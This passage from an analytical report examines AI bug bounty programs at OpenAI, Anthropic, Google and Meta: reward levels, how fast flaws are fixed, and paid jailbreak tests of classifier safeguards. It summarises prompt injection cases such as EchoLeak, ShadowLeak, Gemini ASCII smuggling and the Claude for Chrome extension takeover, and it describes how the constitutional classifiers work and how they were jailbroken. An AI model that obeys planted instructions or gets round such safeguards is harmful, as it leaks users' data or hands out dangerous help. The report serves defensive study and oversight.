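Bugcrowd's average covers only the previous three months, as htxt noted in 2023 and Quinn in 2026, so the ratio in the last column helps show whether a company paid its maximum reward in that period. If OpenAI had paid one researcher $100,000 in the three months to March 2026, it would have needed about 170 rewards in that period to bring the average down to $591, even if all the others had been zero. It rewarded 208 flaws in the year to March 2026, or about 52 a quarter. OpenAI therefore almost certainly paid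 nobody the maximum that quarter, and it probably spent about $31,000 on rewards in total, less than a third of the maximum reward.

Most researchers earn less than the average, because a few large rewards pull it up. Rewards for the 14 flaws in April 2023 totaled about $18,000, and one reward of $6,500 made up 36% of that. Without it, the average falls to $887. Pringle found that most of the rewards were $200 to $300.

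Raising the maximum had no obvious effect on the number of rewarded flaws. OpenAI rewarded about 7 a month up to August 2024, about 13 a month from then until it raised the maximum, and about 17 a month over the following year. But the number was already rising before the change, and OpenAI was adding products and users throughout. This fits the pattern in ordinary software, where higher pay increases the number of reports only slightly. However, the $100,000 maximum was for exceptional finds, and one of those would matter more than a hundred minor ones, so counting all rewarded flaws is a poor test of whether the new maximum worked.

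At its 2026 average payout per flaw, OpenAI would have paid about $123,000 for the year's 208 flaws. That average was only slightly higher than the $540 that Walshe and Simpson found on HackerOne seven years earlier, before adjusting for inflation, even though OpenAI already had more than 400 million weekly users in March 2025.

OpenAI sometimes offered more for particular kinds of flaw. For five weeks in spring 2025, it paid between $400 and $13,000 for access control flaws, according to eWeek. The Meta chatbot leak came from a flaw of this kind, and Meta's $10,000 reward for reporting it would have been near the top of OpenAI's temporary range.

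### The November 2026 increase

OpenAI made a much larger change on 2 November 2026. It raised rewards to encourage researchers to look for flaws that its own testing "may have missed", according to the announcement carried by Targeted News Service. A critical flaw in a core product can now earn a base reward of up to $30,000. An exceptional one can still earn up to $100,000, and bonuses can bring the total to $172,000. Pogorelec reports that the midpoints of the reward ranges for medium, high and critical flaws more than quadrupled on average. Good reports earn a multiplier on the base reward, and a five-tier loyalty scheme gives larger bonuses to those in higher tiers.

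A higher maximum costs a company very little if it rarely pays it. If OpenAI paid its top reward once every five years, raising it from $20,000 to $100,000 would cost $16,000 a year. Raising the middle of the ranges costs far more, because many more reports qualify. Suppose that 80% of OpenAI's rewards before November were for low-severity flaws at $250 each. To reach an average of $591, the other 20% must have earned about $1,955 each. If OpenAI quadrupled those and left the low ones alone, the new average would be:

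0.8 × $250 + 0.2 × $7,820 = $1,764.

At 208 flaws a year, OpenAI's annual spending would rise from about $123,000 to $367,000. The 80% is a guess, but spending would rise even if the true figure were different. The November change is better evidence of a real interest in reports than the March 2025 increase, because a company that mainly wanted an impressive headline would not need to spend the extra money.

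OpenAI also applied the new ranges to reports still awaiting a reward, and promised to pay the difference on rewards from the previous 30 days. Researchers had already sent those reports, so the extra money can't have prompted them. It may persuade researchers that OpenAI will treat them fairly next time, and it removes a reason to feel cheated by bad timing.

No average for the period since the increase appears to be public. From February 2027, Bugcrowd's three-month average will no longer include rewards paid before the increase. If it stays near $600, either almost all the flaws are minor or OpenAI is rating them low.

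### Totals at Anthropic and Meta

In May 2026, HackerOne's page for Anthropic's bounty showed $550,835 in rewards and 429 reports, an average of $1,284 per report. That is more than twice OpenAI's average that spring, but the comparison is rough because Anthropic's figure covers the life of the program and OpenAI's covers three months.

Some of Anthropic's rewards are also small by design. It may pay $100 for a report that leads only to a warning in its documentation, or for a flaw that Anthropic coordinates with another company to fix. If 100 of the 429 reports earned $100 each, the remaining 329 earned an average of $1,644. These small rewards lower the average, but researchers earn more than they would if Anthropic rejected the reports.

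In 2024, Meta paid $2.3 million for nearly 600 valid reports, or about $3,800 each. It received nearly 10,000 reports in total, so only about 6% earned a reward, and the average across all reports was about $230. Nearly 200 researchers shared the money, averaging about $11,500 each for the year. Meta doesn't list payments for AI products separately, so the totals can't show whether it pays well for AI flaws.

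Google's bounty for open-source software received 192 reports in 2025 and rewarded 62 of them, according to heise's *Google*, paying about $327,000 in total. The mean was therefore $5,300 per paid report but only $1,700 per report received. A company can honestly publish either figure, so comparisons between companies are misleading unless both use the same one.

### Google's AI rewards

Over $890,000 of the $17.1 million that Google paid researchers in 2025 was for AI flaws, according to SecurityWeek's *Google Paid Out $17 Million in Bug Bounty Rewards in 2025*. The AI share was:

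$890,000 ÷ $17,100,000 = 5.2%.

Google paid researchers about four times as much for flaws in Chrome as for AI flaws, and about four times as much for flaws in its cloud services. The top earner on Google's leaderboard made $811,000, nearly as much as everyone who reported AI flaws combined.

But in 2024 Google received about 150 AI reports and paid $55,000 for them, according to MediaPost's *Google Paid $11.8M In Bug Bounties In 2024*. That was under 0.5% of its rewards for the year. Over the next year, its AI spending rose sixteenfold, while its total spending rose by a little over 40%.

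Nearly half of the 2025 sum came from one invitation-only Google event in Tokyo. At such events, researchers attack chosen products over a short period. ITPro's *Google spent $10 million on bug bounty payouts last year* describes one on language models in 2023, and Google lists four for 2025.

| Event or period | Reports | Rewards | Mean per report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model event, 2023 | 35 | $87,000 | $2,500 |
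| All AI reports, 2024 | About 150 | $55,000 | $370 |
| AI event in Tokyo, April 2025 | 70 | $400,000 | $5,700 |
| Cloud event in Sunnyvale, June 2025 | 130 | $1.6 million | $12,300 |
| Las Vegas event, August 2025 | 77 | $380,000 | $4,900 |
| Mexico City event, including AI, 2025 | 107 | $566,000 | $5,300 |

On these figures, the average report in Tokyo earned more than 15 times as much as the average AI report in 2024. Much of the gap probably comes from counting different things. heise describes the 70 Tokyo reports as valid, while the 150 from 2024 seem to include everything Google received. Only one in six of those 150, about 25, led to important improvements. If Google paid for only those 25, they earned an average of $2,200 each, and the Tokyo reports earned 2.6 times as much. The true multiple is probably between 2.6 and 15.

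The Tokyo mean is also close to the means for Las Vegas and Mexico City, and less than half the mean for the cloud event. Google therefore seems to have paid about as much for AI flaws in Tokyo as it pays when it invites good researchers and gives them a specific target. This fits Zrahia and colleagues' finding that private programs receive better reports.

Invitations don't explain the whole increase. Google opened its dedicated AI bounty to the public in October 2025, with clearer rules and reward amounts. According to heise, the program has already paid $390,000, about seven times what Google paid for AI flaws in all of 2024. Some of that may have come from the Mexico City event, which also covered AI. Google had also put AI into many more products by then, so the new rules can't account for all of the growth.

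Google's older programs show that a large advertised maximum can be a real offer. Google (2024) acknowledged that in 2023 nobody claimed two of its biggest rewards for breaking Chrome. But in 2025, a year before it cut its Chrome rewards, it paid $250,000 to researchers who chained several flaws together to escape the browser's sandbox, the barrier that keeps a malicious web page away from the rest of the computer. When a maximum goes unpaid for a year or two, the reason may just be that the work required is very difficult.

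### How companies price AI flaws against ordinary ones

At launch, the top reward in Google's AI bounty was $20,000, for an attack that changes a victim's account or data in a flagship product, and $15,000 for the same attack in a standard product (SecurityWeek). Other Google programs had much higher maximums of $151,515, $250,000 and $300,000 (Google, 2025). Similarly, OpenAI's safety bounty pays at most $7,500, compared with the $100,000 its security bounty offered at the time. When Quinn looked, the safety bounty was only a few days old and had paid two rewards averaging $500.

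Most companies don't offer lower rewards for AI flaws, though. Piao and colleagues found 33 bounty programs that accepted reports of AI flaws and published what they paid for them.

| Price of AI flaws compared with ordinary flaws | Programs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Same scale | 20 | 61% |
| Higher than most ordinary flaws of similar severity | 9 | 27% |
| Lower | 4 | 12% |

The nine that pay more tend to class their AI products as core assets. Even among these nine, the top reward for an AI flaw never exceeded the top reward for an ordinary one. Piao and colleagues suggest the four that pay less may see AI flaws as less damaging or easier to find.

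Companies look more generous in this table than they are, because it leaves out every program that doesn't accept AI flaws. A company that pays nothing for jailbreaks but uses its normal scale for data leaks through a chatbot can still count as "same scale". Developers usually pay nothing for reports of the kinds of model behaviour that most of them exclude. The main exceptions are the prizes some developers offer for universal jailbreaks in invitation-only tests.

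A lower price for AI flaws can still be reasonable. A researcher who is in it for the money needs a reward large enough to cover the time spent on failed searches:

break-even reward = days of work × value of a day ÷ chance of success.

A researcher who could earn $1,000 a day elsewhere would need a reward of $180,000 to justify spending 60 days on a chain of Chrome flaws with a one-in-three chance of success. A prompt injection that takes two days and has a one-in-two chance would need to pay only $4,000. Google would be wasting money if it offered $180,000 for the prompt injection too, even if both did the same damage.

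By the same formula, this researcher could justify spending about 0.3 days, or a little over two hours, on a search with even odds of earning $591, OpenAI's average reward in spring 2026. That is enough time to report a flaw found by chance, but not to analyze a complicated agent in depth. Professionals aim for the large rewards, not the average, but they can only judge their chances of getting one from what the company has paid before, and OpenAI's published average gave them little reason to expect one.

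### Why a low average is ambiguous

A low average payout could mean that researchers found only minor flaws, that the company rated serious flaws as minor, or that its rewards are small at every level. In the hypothetical programs below, each company pays a total of $59,000 for 100 reports. Each cell lists figures for low, medium, high and critical flaws, in that order.

| Program | True severity of the 100 flaws | Company's ratings | Reward at each level | Average |
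|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minor flaws, fairly rated | 76, 20, 4, 0 | 76, 20, 4, 0 | $250, $1,000, $5,000, $20,000 | $590 |
| Serious flaws, rated one level too low | 40, 36, 20, 4 | 76, 20, 4, 0 | $250, $1,000, $5,000, $20,000 | $590 |
| Serious flaws, fairly rated, low rewards | 40, 36, 20, 4 | 40, 36, 20, 4 | $100, $250, $1,100, $6,000 | $590 |

If the companies published only their averages, nobody could tell them apart. If they published the number of flaws at each severity level, outsiders would see that the company with low rewards had received four critical reports and paid $6,000 for each. The company that underrates its flaws would still look exactly like the one with minor flaws, even though it should have paid $226,000 for its 100 reports and saved $167,000 by marking them down. Someone outside the company would have to re-rate a sample of the reports to detect this. CVSS scores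 make re-rating easier for flaws in code, since anyone with the details can redo the calculation. Prompt injections and jailbreaks have no scoring system that developers accept as widely, so a company can mark them down more easily.

Even if a company rates reports fairly, its bounty program may receive only minor ones because nobody capable of finding the serious flaws has looked. The company can check this against its other testing. If hired testers found three critical flaws in a product in a year when bounty participants found none, the bounty's low average payout reflects a weak search. Developers have these records for their own products but don't include them in the totals they publish.

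## How quickly reports are answered and flaws fixed

A company can pay a researcher well and still leave the flaw open for months. It helps to separate how long the company takes to acknowledge a report, decide whether it is valid, pay for it, and fix the flaw. Only the fix makes users safer, and developers promise less about when they will fix a flaw than about when they will acknowledge a report.

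In HackerOne's analysis of resolved reports from the programs it hosts, half received a first response within about 24 hours. Payment takes much longer, an average of 27 business days (more than five weeks) after triage, according to HackerOne's *The Journey to 100% Responsive Programs*. Some companies pay once they have confirmed a flaw, and others wait until they have fixed it. Paying early is fairer to researchers, who cannot control how quickly a company fixes a flaw, but a researcher still waiting for money has more reason to keep asking about the fix.

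### What developers promise

Anthropic promises to acknowledge a report within three business days, and OpenAI aims to do the same. An automatic email would be enough to meet that target. Neither company's policy sets a deadline for a decision, a payment or a fix. Anthropic promises to "promptly take appropriate steps" against a confirmed flaw "to the extent feasible", and OpenAI offers updates when it has something noteworthy to share.

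Piao and colleagues found a concrete response timeline in 65% of the policies that mention AI, against 31% of the others. The policies that mention AI also tend to be fuller in general, so the difference may have little to do with AI. Both figures are probably too high, because the category also seems to include phrases like "as soon as possible". A company that promises to respond to a report by a certain time also hasn't necessarily promised to fix the flaw by any date.

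Anthropic is stricter about flaws it finds in other people's software. *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) announced that from January 2027 Anthropic will normally give companies and open-source maintainers 30 days before it publishes a high-severity or critical flaw, and 45 days for less serious ones. The limit had been 90 days. If attackers are already using the flaw, the limit is seven days. Researchers who find flaws in Anthropic's own products can't set such a deadline, because the bounty rules require written permission to publish.

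Anthropic should be able to meet the timetable it sets for open-source maintainers, since many of them have far fewer engineers and Anthropic can update its own servers whenever it likes. The comparison is a little unfair to Anthropic, because a publication deadline doesn't oblige anyone to fix anything. Anthropic also allows more time for software that is hard to update and sends maintainers a patch where it can.

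Anthropic shortened the limits because, it reports, a flaw one AI model can find is increasingly likely to be found by someone else running another model. It gives no figures. *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a blogger whose AI agents found a way to exploit a flaw after he told them only roughly what it was about, well before a patch was public.

A delay in fixing a reported flaw is more dangerous when attackers are likely to find the same flaw quickly. Suppose an attacker has a 2% chance each month of finding an open flaw. Over a four-month repair, the chance that the attacker finds it is about 8%. If the monthly chance is 20%, the four-month chance rises to 59%, and even a one-month repair leaves a 20% chance.

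### What happened to some published reports

Finders and journalists have published dates for some flaws in AI products. Finders reported some of the eight below to the developer through a bounty and others through an ordinary security contact.

| Product and effect of the flaw | Reported | Fixed | Time to fix | Published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta AI: users could read other people's conversations | 26 December 2024 | 24 January 2025 | 29 days | July 2025 |
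| Microsoft 365 Copilot ("EchoLeak"): an email could make it leak a company's data | January 2025 | May 2025, after a first attempt in April | About 4 months | 11 June 2025 |
| ChatGPT: a link could submit an attacker's prompt as the user's own | 15 April 2025 | 30 April, incompletely; more changes by 11 July | 87 days to the later changes | Planned for 14 July 2025 |
| Claude Code: planted text could leak a programmer's data | 26 May 2025 | 6 June 2025 | 11 days | After the fix |
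| ChatGPT's Deep Research ("ShadowLeak"): an email could make it leak an inbox | 18 June 2025 | Early August 2025 | About 7 weeks | After 3 September 2025 |
| Gemini: invisible text in emails and invitations could steer its summaries | September 2025 | Google declined | – | By 8 October 2025 |
| Claude: a document could make it send a user's data to an attacker | 25 October 2025 | No fix reported by 30 October | – | Late October 2025 |
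| Claude for Chrome: another browser extension could start tasks in a user's email | 21 May 2026 | Still open on 14 July 2026 | At least 54 days | July 2026 |

The fastest repair was to Claude Code. According to Embrace The Red's *Claude Code*, Anthropic quickly rated the flaw 7.1 out of 10 and reported a fix 11 days after receiving the report. The researcher had proposed a simple change to make the tool ask before running certain commands. Claude Code updates itself, so most users would have received the fix without doing anything.

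EchoLeak took much longer to fix. In *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked* (Goldman, 2025), Adir Gruss, a co-founder of Aim Security, which found the flaw, called the delay "on the (very) high side". He blamed it partly on the novelty of the attack, since the right teams at Microsoft had to learn about it first. Microsoft tried a fix in April and discovered related problems in May. It told Goldman that it had fixed the flaw before any customers were affected.

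EchoLeak's novelty only partly excuses the time Microsoft took to fix it. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes an earlier flaw in the same product, which a researcher found in February 2024 and Microsoft fixed that July. That attack also began with an email and ended with Copilot leaking information from the user's inbox, although the user had to click a link. EchoLeak needed no click and got past more defences, but by 2025 Microsoft had already spent several months on a similar problem.

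OpenAI's first repair of the ChatGPT link flaw was fast but incomplete. Tenable's *OpenAI ChatGPT Prompt Injection via ?q= Parameter in Web Interface* (2025) records that OpenAI had a fix running for 1% of users within a week and for everyone after 15 days. Six days later, Tenable, a security company, noticed that the problem was still there and sent suggestions at OpenAI's request. At the end of June, Tenable warned that it would publish in two weeks, and OpenAI reported further changes three days before the planned date. The deadline may have sped up the work, though OpenAI had already told Tenable on 7 June that it was still working on a fix. If a company measured only the time to its first attempt, it could truthfully report that a repair like this took 15 days.

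OpenAI fixed the ShadowLeak flaw before it acknowledged the report. The security company Radware had reported the flaw through Bugcrowd, which passed the report to OpenAI the next day. The timeline in Security Affairs' *ShadowLeak* shows that OpenAI fixed the flaw in early August without telling Radware. OpenAI acknowledged the flaw on 3 September, 77 days after the report. Radware still praised OpenAI's collaboration. Users were safer from August, but a finder who doesn't know about a fix can't test it. OpenAI's bounty had once been much quicker to respond. Fortune (2023) reported the day after it opened that OpenAI was accepting or rejecting reports within two hours on average.

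These cases are a biased sample. Anthropic's and OpenAI's bounties had each dealt with more than 400 reports by May 2026, but the table includes only three flaws in Anthropic's products and two in OpenAI's. Researchers are more likely to write about a striking flaw or a developer that annoyed them, and Aim, Tenable and Radware also gain from the publicity because they sell security products. But a developer that withholds permission to publish can keep some of its slowest repairs private. The table therefore can't give an average fix time or rank the developers, but it shows that a serious flaw can stay open for months even at a company with many engineers.

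### Reports closed without a fix

A quick decision can also be wrong. Anthropic closed the October 2025 report about Claude leaking user data after an hour, replying that the issue was "explicitly out of scope" because it was a matter of model safety, as quoted in Embrace The Red's *Claude Pirate*. Five days later, Anthropic confirmed that such flaws are in scope and that it should not have closed the report. Embrace The Red attributes the closure to "a process hiccup". According to SecurityWeek, Anthropic reversed its decision after the researcher had published.

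The mistake is understandable because the flaw involved both code and model behaviour, which Anthropic treats separately. Planted text fooled the model, and Claude's network settings then let the data out. The researcher thought those settings made it a security flaw, and Anthropic later agreed. The original decision would still have scored very well on triage time because it was made quickly.

The same route for extracting data later appeared in a newer Anthropic product, Cowork. Willison (2026), in *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files*, relayed a demonstration by the security firm Prompt Armor in mid-January, 81 days after the original report. Even if Anthropic had fixed the first product by then, Cowork had the same flaw.

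Google gave a different reason for not fixing the Gemini flaw. Android Authority's *Google says it won't fix Gemini security flaw* (2025) reports that Google called it social engineering, meaning a trick played on a person, and left users responsible for avoiding it. But Infopackets' *Google Dismisses 'ASCII Smuggling' Attack in Gemini* explains that the characters used in the attack are invisible to users but readable by an AI system, so even a careful user has little chance of spotting the instruction. Google's argument would have been stronger if it had claimed that the planted text could do little damage.

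Google also turned away reports about Antigravity, its AI programming tool, in late 2025. Willison (2025) quotes a researcher who reported a way to leak data and was told this was "intended behavior". Another finder, whose account appears in the AI Incident Database's *Indirect Prompt Injection in AI IDEs* (2025), was told that a prompt injection was expected behaviour or a known issue, and out of scope. These answers differ because a company may be working on a known issue but has no reason to change behaviour it intended.

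The Claude for Chrome case shows what can go wrong when a company closes a report as a duplicate of an earlier one. In April 2026, the security company LayerX found that other browser extensions could take control of it. LayerX says Anthropic replied that it already knew about the flaw and would fix it in the next version, then issued only a partial fix. That fix limited other extensions to nine preset tasks, which The Hacker News (2026) calls "a real improvement". But three of the nine read the user's email, documents or calendar, and in May another firm, Manifold Security, showed that a rogue extension could still start them.

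Anthropic acknowledged Manifold's report the next day, then closed it because the earlier report "remains open pending a complete fix". According to The Hacker News, however, Anthropic had marked its internal report resolved before 9 June. Manifold had suggested a one-line fix, but on 7 July it found the relevant code unchanged, eight releases after the version it had tested.

An attacker first needs a rogue extension in the user's browser. The danger then depends on the user's settings, because by default Claude still asks the user to approve the task. Manifold rated the flaw's severity 7.7 out of 10 with those approvals and 9.6 without them. Anthropic had a better case for closing Manifold's second report, about an option that turns approvals off. Only Claude's own extension can set that option, and The Hacker News agrees that outsiders can't currently exploit it.

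Closing a report as a duplicate is fair when the company can show that it found the flaw first. According to *Even Claude agrees*, a researcher named Guan reported a flaw in Claude Code's sandbox on 3 April 2026, and Anthropic closed the report as a duplicate of an internal finding, pointing to a public code change it had shipped on 31 March. Guan didn't dispute the dates. In the Chrome case, Anthropic had published nothing comparable by mid-July, so outsiders couldn't tell whether it was still working on a fix or had decided to accept the risk.

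### Why a model is harder to fix than code

When engineers repair a flaw in code, they can write a test that repeats the attack and run it before every release. Outsiders can sometimes check for the flaw too. The Hacker News confirmed the Claude for Chrome flaw by unpacking the current version and reading its code.

A filter or further training usually just makes an attack on a model succeed less often. Suppose an attack works on 20% of attempts and retraining cuts that to 2%. An attacker who can keep trying now needs 35 attempts, rather than four, for a better than even chance of success. That is a real improvement, especially if the developer can spot repeated attempts, but the flaw remains. Testing can't prove that it has gone, either. If staff try the attack 300 times and it never works, they can be 95% confident only that its success rate is below about 1%.

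Those tests also cover only the wording that staff tried. Reddy and Gujral (2025) note in *EchoLeak* that ordinary language is too flexible to check against strict rules. A filter that blocks one malicious email may let a politer version through. The flaw can also return in the next model, because new training may weaken a refusal learned earlier. A developer therefore has to keep old attacks, with variations, and run them against each new model.

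When an attack works nearly every time, staff can detect a large improvement with a few dozen attempts after the repair, but if it worked only once in 200 attempts to begin with, they need thousands to measure any change. This difference helps explain why OpenAI's safety bounty keeps its top reward, according to SecurityWeek, for serious problems that researchers can reproduce consistently.

Developers can avoid much of this difficulty by changing the software around the model. EchoLeak worked only if Copilot obeyed a planted instruction and the app automatically sent data to an outside server. Engineers can block that transfer in code and test the block, which should hold however an attacker words the email. The model is still as easy to fool, though, so another attacker may find a different way to extract data. SecurityWeek reports that Radware confirmed its ShadowLeak attack no longer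 worked but believed "a fairly large threat surface" remained. Gruss told Goldman that a lasting solution would require either a new design that separates trusted instructions from untrusted data or mandatory controls around every agent.

Developers have fewer ways to fix a jailbreak that draws out dangerous information, because the answer itself is harmful. They can't prevent the harm by blocking a transfer to somebody else, so they have to rely mostly on training, filters and monitoring. Anthropic, for instance, put an updated version of its filters through another round of paid testing in 2025.

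### From single repairs to general ones

Developers publish very little about how often reports lead to changes. Google is a partial exception. It says that about one in six reports led to "key improvements" in the first year of its AI bounty. But it doesn't say what it improved, how long the work took, or how many of the other reports described real flaws that it chose not to fix.

Anthropic is attempting a general fix for Claude Code's permission prompt, which would replace case-by-case repairs. One such fix can be worth more than many separate repairs, and Moussouris wants companies to make them when the same mistake keeps coming back. The attempt is good evidence that Anthropic's engineers learned something from the reports.

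Until that fix arrives, however, some flaws may remain unfixed after Anthropic has closed the reports about them as duplicates. Anthropic could reduce that risk by keeping those reports open until the new design ships, then asking the researchers to retry their old methods. If those methods fail and new ways around the request become rare, the general fix will have done more than a long series of quick patches.

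## What paid tests of model safeguards found and changed

Most public bounties exclude jailbreaks that could help someone build a weapon, but Anthropic and OpenAI have paid selected people to look for them. These tests are the most direct evidence on whether paying outsiders makes a model itself safer. Anthropic has published results for most of its rounds, while OpenAI appears to have published none.

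### How a classifier safeguard works

Anthropic's classifiers are separate models that read a conversation with Claude and block it if it becomes dangerous. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes the first version. The team starts with a "constitution", a list of the kinds of content that are permitted, such as explanations of school chemistry, and forbidden, such as instructions for purifying restricted chemicals. A language model then writes many example questions and answers of both kinds, and the team translates and rewords them to add variety.

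The team trains two classifiers on these examples. One checks the user's prompt, and the other checks the reply as the model writes it. After each word or part of a word, the second classifier estimates how likely the full reply is to be harmful. If the estimate exceeds a threshold, the system stops the reply.

A lower threshold stops more attacks but also blocks more harmless requests. The prototype that outsiders attacked in 2024 refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, which would have made it useless as a product. Sharma and colleagues then built an improved version, covering only chemical weapons, that raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points and the cost of running the model by 23.7%. When they applied the improved method to the prototype's full range of topics, it refused about 1.74% of traffic, which is the fairer comparison with 44%.

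Refusals have since fallen further. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that flagged 0.05% of traffic in December 2025 and used less than a twentieth of the computing power of the older design. A safeguard that refuses so few requests is practical to leave on, so finding its weaknesses matters more than finding the prototype's.

### The 2024 program and the 2025 public challenge

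In August 2024 Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak of the prototype. About 800 people applied, Anthropic invited 405, and 183 took an active part. Sharma and colleagues estimate that participants spent 4,720 hours on it, with a plausible range of 3,242 to 7,417. To win, a participant had to use one method to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A language model scored each answer against a checklist of key details, and an answer counted if it earned at least half the score of a typical answer from a model without safeguards.

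Nobody won the full reward. Participants sent in 113 reports, nine of which showed the model answering more than six questions. When Sharma and colleagues counted only answers as detailed as the unguarded model's, no report had more than five. Anthropic still paid $95,000 because it scaled the rewards to the number of questions answered. That total includes almost $3,000 for surveys about hours worked.

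One report seemed to contain answers to all ten questions. Sharma and colleagues traced this to an error in the surrounding software, which let some text through after the classifier had flagged it. They did not count it as a classifier failure. That is reasonable in a study of classifiers, but an attacker would still have received the text. Anthropic has since said that it recognises jailbreaks caused by such errors as legitimate vulnerabilities.

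The next test was open to the public. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours between 3 and 10 February 2025 trying to get a demonstration system to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. The system held for five days. Four entrants then got answers to all eight questions, and Anthropic judged that one of them had used a universal jailbreak and another a borderline one. It paid the four a total of $55,000.

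Anthropic launched the challenge without prizes and added them on the third day, offering $20,000 for the first universal jailbreak and $10,000 for the first person to pass every level by any method. All four successes came after that. The prizes may have attracted better attackers or persuaded people to continue, but the winners may simply have needed more time. According to Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), each worked for at least 33 hours, and the average was 50.

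Anthropic uses that average to show that its later rewards are generous. At a maximum of $26,000, a skilled person who needs 50 hours would earn $520 an hour. But this leaves out everyone who fails. Dividing the February prizes by all the hours worked gives:

$55,000 ÷ 3,700 = about $15 an hour.

The same calculation for the 2024 program, excluding survey payments, gives about $19 an hour. Few experienced security researchers would work at that rate, so these tests may have missed people who could have broken the system.

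### Tests on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Opus 4 and Sonnet 4.5

Anthropic's next program tested an unreleased set of classifiers guarding Claude 3.7 Sonnet and offered up to $25,000 (Anthropic, 2025). The program ended on 18 May 2025, and four days later Anthropic moved the participants to a continuing program on the new Claude Opus 4.

Neither announcement included results, but Cunningham and colleagues later published results for four systems, without saying which announced program each belongs to. Judging by the models guarded, the first row below appears to cover the May program and the next two its successor. Participants had eight questions, and a jailbreak counts as "serious" if it answered more than five of them with at least half the unguarded model's score.

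| Guarded model and safeguard | Attempts | Serious jailbreaks | Serious jailbreaks per 100,000 attempts | Jailbreaks that answered all eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, separate classifiers for prompt and reply | 695,000 | 13 | 1.9 | 4 |
| Claude Opus 4, one classifier that reads both together | 226,000 | 2 | 0.9 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4, cheap first check and stronger second check | 569,000 | 5 | 0.9 | 0 |
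| Claude Sonnet 4.5, version built for everyday use | 198,000 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |

The four people who fully broke the first system reported spending an average of 27 hours, and the one who broke the second reported 100. Participants spent about 1,736 hours on the last system. Cunningham and colleagues give maximum rewards of $25,000 to $35,000 for these rounds, but not the number of participants or the total paid in any of them.

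The rate of serious jailbreaks fell after the first system, but the counts are small. If the first two systems were equally strong, chance would produce a gap this favourable to the second about one time in four. The three later systems combined had 8 serious jailbreaks in 993,000 attempts, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the first. Chance would produce a gap that large less than one time in 20, so the improvement was probably real.

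Anthropic also changed the contest for the last two systems. It replaced four of the eight questions and gave participants the old ones, with their marking schemes, for practice. It raised the maximum reward to $35,000 and reduced rewards for attacks that answered fewer questions. Practice material should make attacks easier to find, but lower partial rewards give people less reason to report an attack that answers six of the eight questions. Together, these changes could raise or lower the count of serious jailbreaks.

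### What Anthropic changed in response

Anthropic used the jailbreak reports to redesign its safeguards. Attacks on the older classifiers revealed weaknesses caused by judging the prompt and the reply separately. Cunningham and colleagues replaced that design with a classifier that judges each reply in light of the prompt, to deal with a whole family of attacks at once.

Anthropic also used old attacks to train and test new classifiers. In one experiment, it divided about 16,000 prompts from the 2024 program by date, had a language model write variations on the earlier ones, and trained a classifier on them. The success rate of the later prompts fell from 11% to 0.53%. Training took 30 to 40 minutes and checking the result another hour or two, although deploying a new classifier can take days.

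That repair made the classifier wrongly block more harmless questions, with the share rising from 17.9% to 21.5% on one set of difficult biology questions. Biologists are therefore wrongly refused more often than the average refusal rate suggests. Anthropic lets some organisations use its models without these filters after checking who they are.

Before releasing Opus 4, Anthropic also replayed attacks that had drawn out detailed answers in the 2024 program. The prototype blocked 93.1% of them and the new classifiers blocked 98.3%, even though the new classifiers were designed to refuse far fewer harmless requests. A company that only wanted publicity from its bounty would have little reason to test new systems against old attacks.

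The tests also played a part in Anthropic's decision to release the model. The company's policy requires stronger protections, called ASL-3, for models that could significantly help people with basic scientific training make such weapons, and Anthropic could not rule this out for Opus 4. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) lists the bounty among the measures that meet the policy's requirements that the company attack its own safeguards and monitor them after release. But Anthropic judged whether it met the overall standard largely by qualitative criteria, so it is hard to say what result would have stopped the release.

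Anthropic says it has effective remedies for every weakness that the bounty and its other testing had found by May 2025. It expects to make small adjustments within 1 to 10 days and larger redesigns within weeks or months. It also estimated that highly effective universal jailbreaks would be publicly available on no more than 10 to 20% of days, or up to 73 days a year. Anthropic considers this a large improvement on earlier models, for which such jailbreaks were always easy to find, but it falls far short of preventing access to dangerous help.

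### OpenAI's biology programs

OpenAI began similar tests in 2025, limited mainly to biological risks. The *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025) opened in July for ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that can carry out tasks for a user. The *GPT‑5 bio bug bounty* (2025) followed in August, and the *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) in April 2026. In July 2026, OpenAI turned the last of these into its continuing private program.

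| Applications opened | Model | What a participant had to do | Top prize |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | ChatGPT agent | Answer ten questions with one prompt | $25,000 |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | Answer ten questions with one prompt, without triggering moderation | $25,000 |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.5, in the Codex desktop app only | Answer five questions with one prompt, without triggering moderation | $25,000 |
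| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 and later models, and GPT-5.5 until 27 July | Defeat a predefined biosafety challenge | $50,000 |

OpenAI does not appear to have published how many people took part in any of these programs, how long they worked, whether anyone won, or what it changed afterwards. It announces the bounty in the system card for GPT-5.5, which describes the model's safety testing. In the passage from the card that thezvi quotes in *GPT 5.5*, OpenAI gives no results and calls the program "public", although it chose the participants. They signed confidentiality agreements covering everything they found, so they can't publish the results either.

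OpenAI may still have learned a lot from these tests. But outsiders can't count them as evidence that its safeguards are strong, because a program with no winners would look the same to them as a program with ten. The increase to $50,000 doesn't show whether anyone won, either. OpenAI might have raised the prize because nobody had won and it wanted more effort, or because people had won and it wanted more reports like theirs.

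Timing also limited what OpenAI's two programs could change, because OpenAI had already released ChatGPT agent and GPT-5 when it invited people to attack them. Anthropic, by contrast, ran its 2024 and May 2025 programs on unreleased safeguards.

Changing the number of questions can change the result even if the safeguard stays the same. Suppose a jailbreak has an 80% chance of answering each question, and the questions are independent. Its chance of answering all of them is:

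- 0.8^10 = 11% with ten questions
- 0.8^5 = 33% with five questions

If the questions were equally hard and moderation never intervened, the same jailbreak would be three times as likely to win the GPT-5.5 contest as the ChatGPT agent contest. Even if OpenAI published the number of winners, readers would need to know about the questions to compare one year with another.

### What a contest without a winner proves

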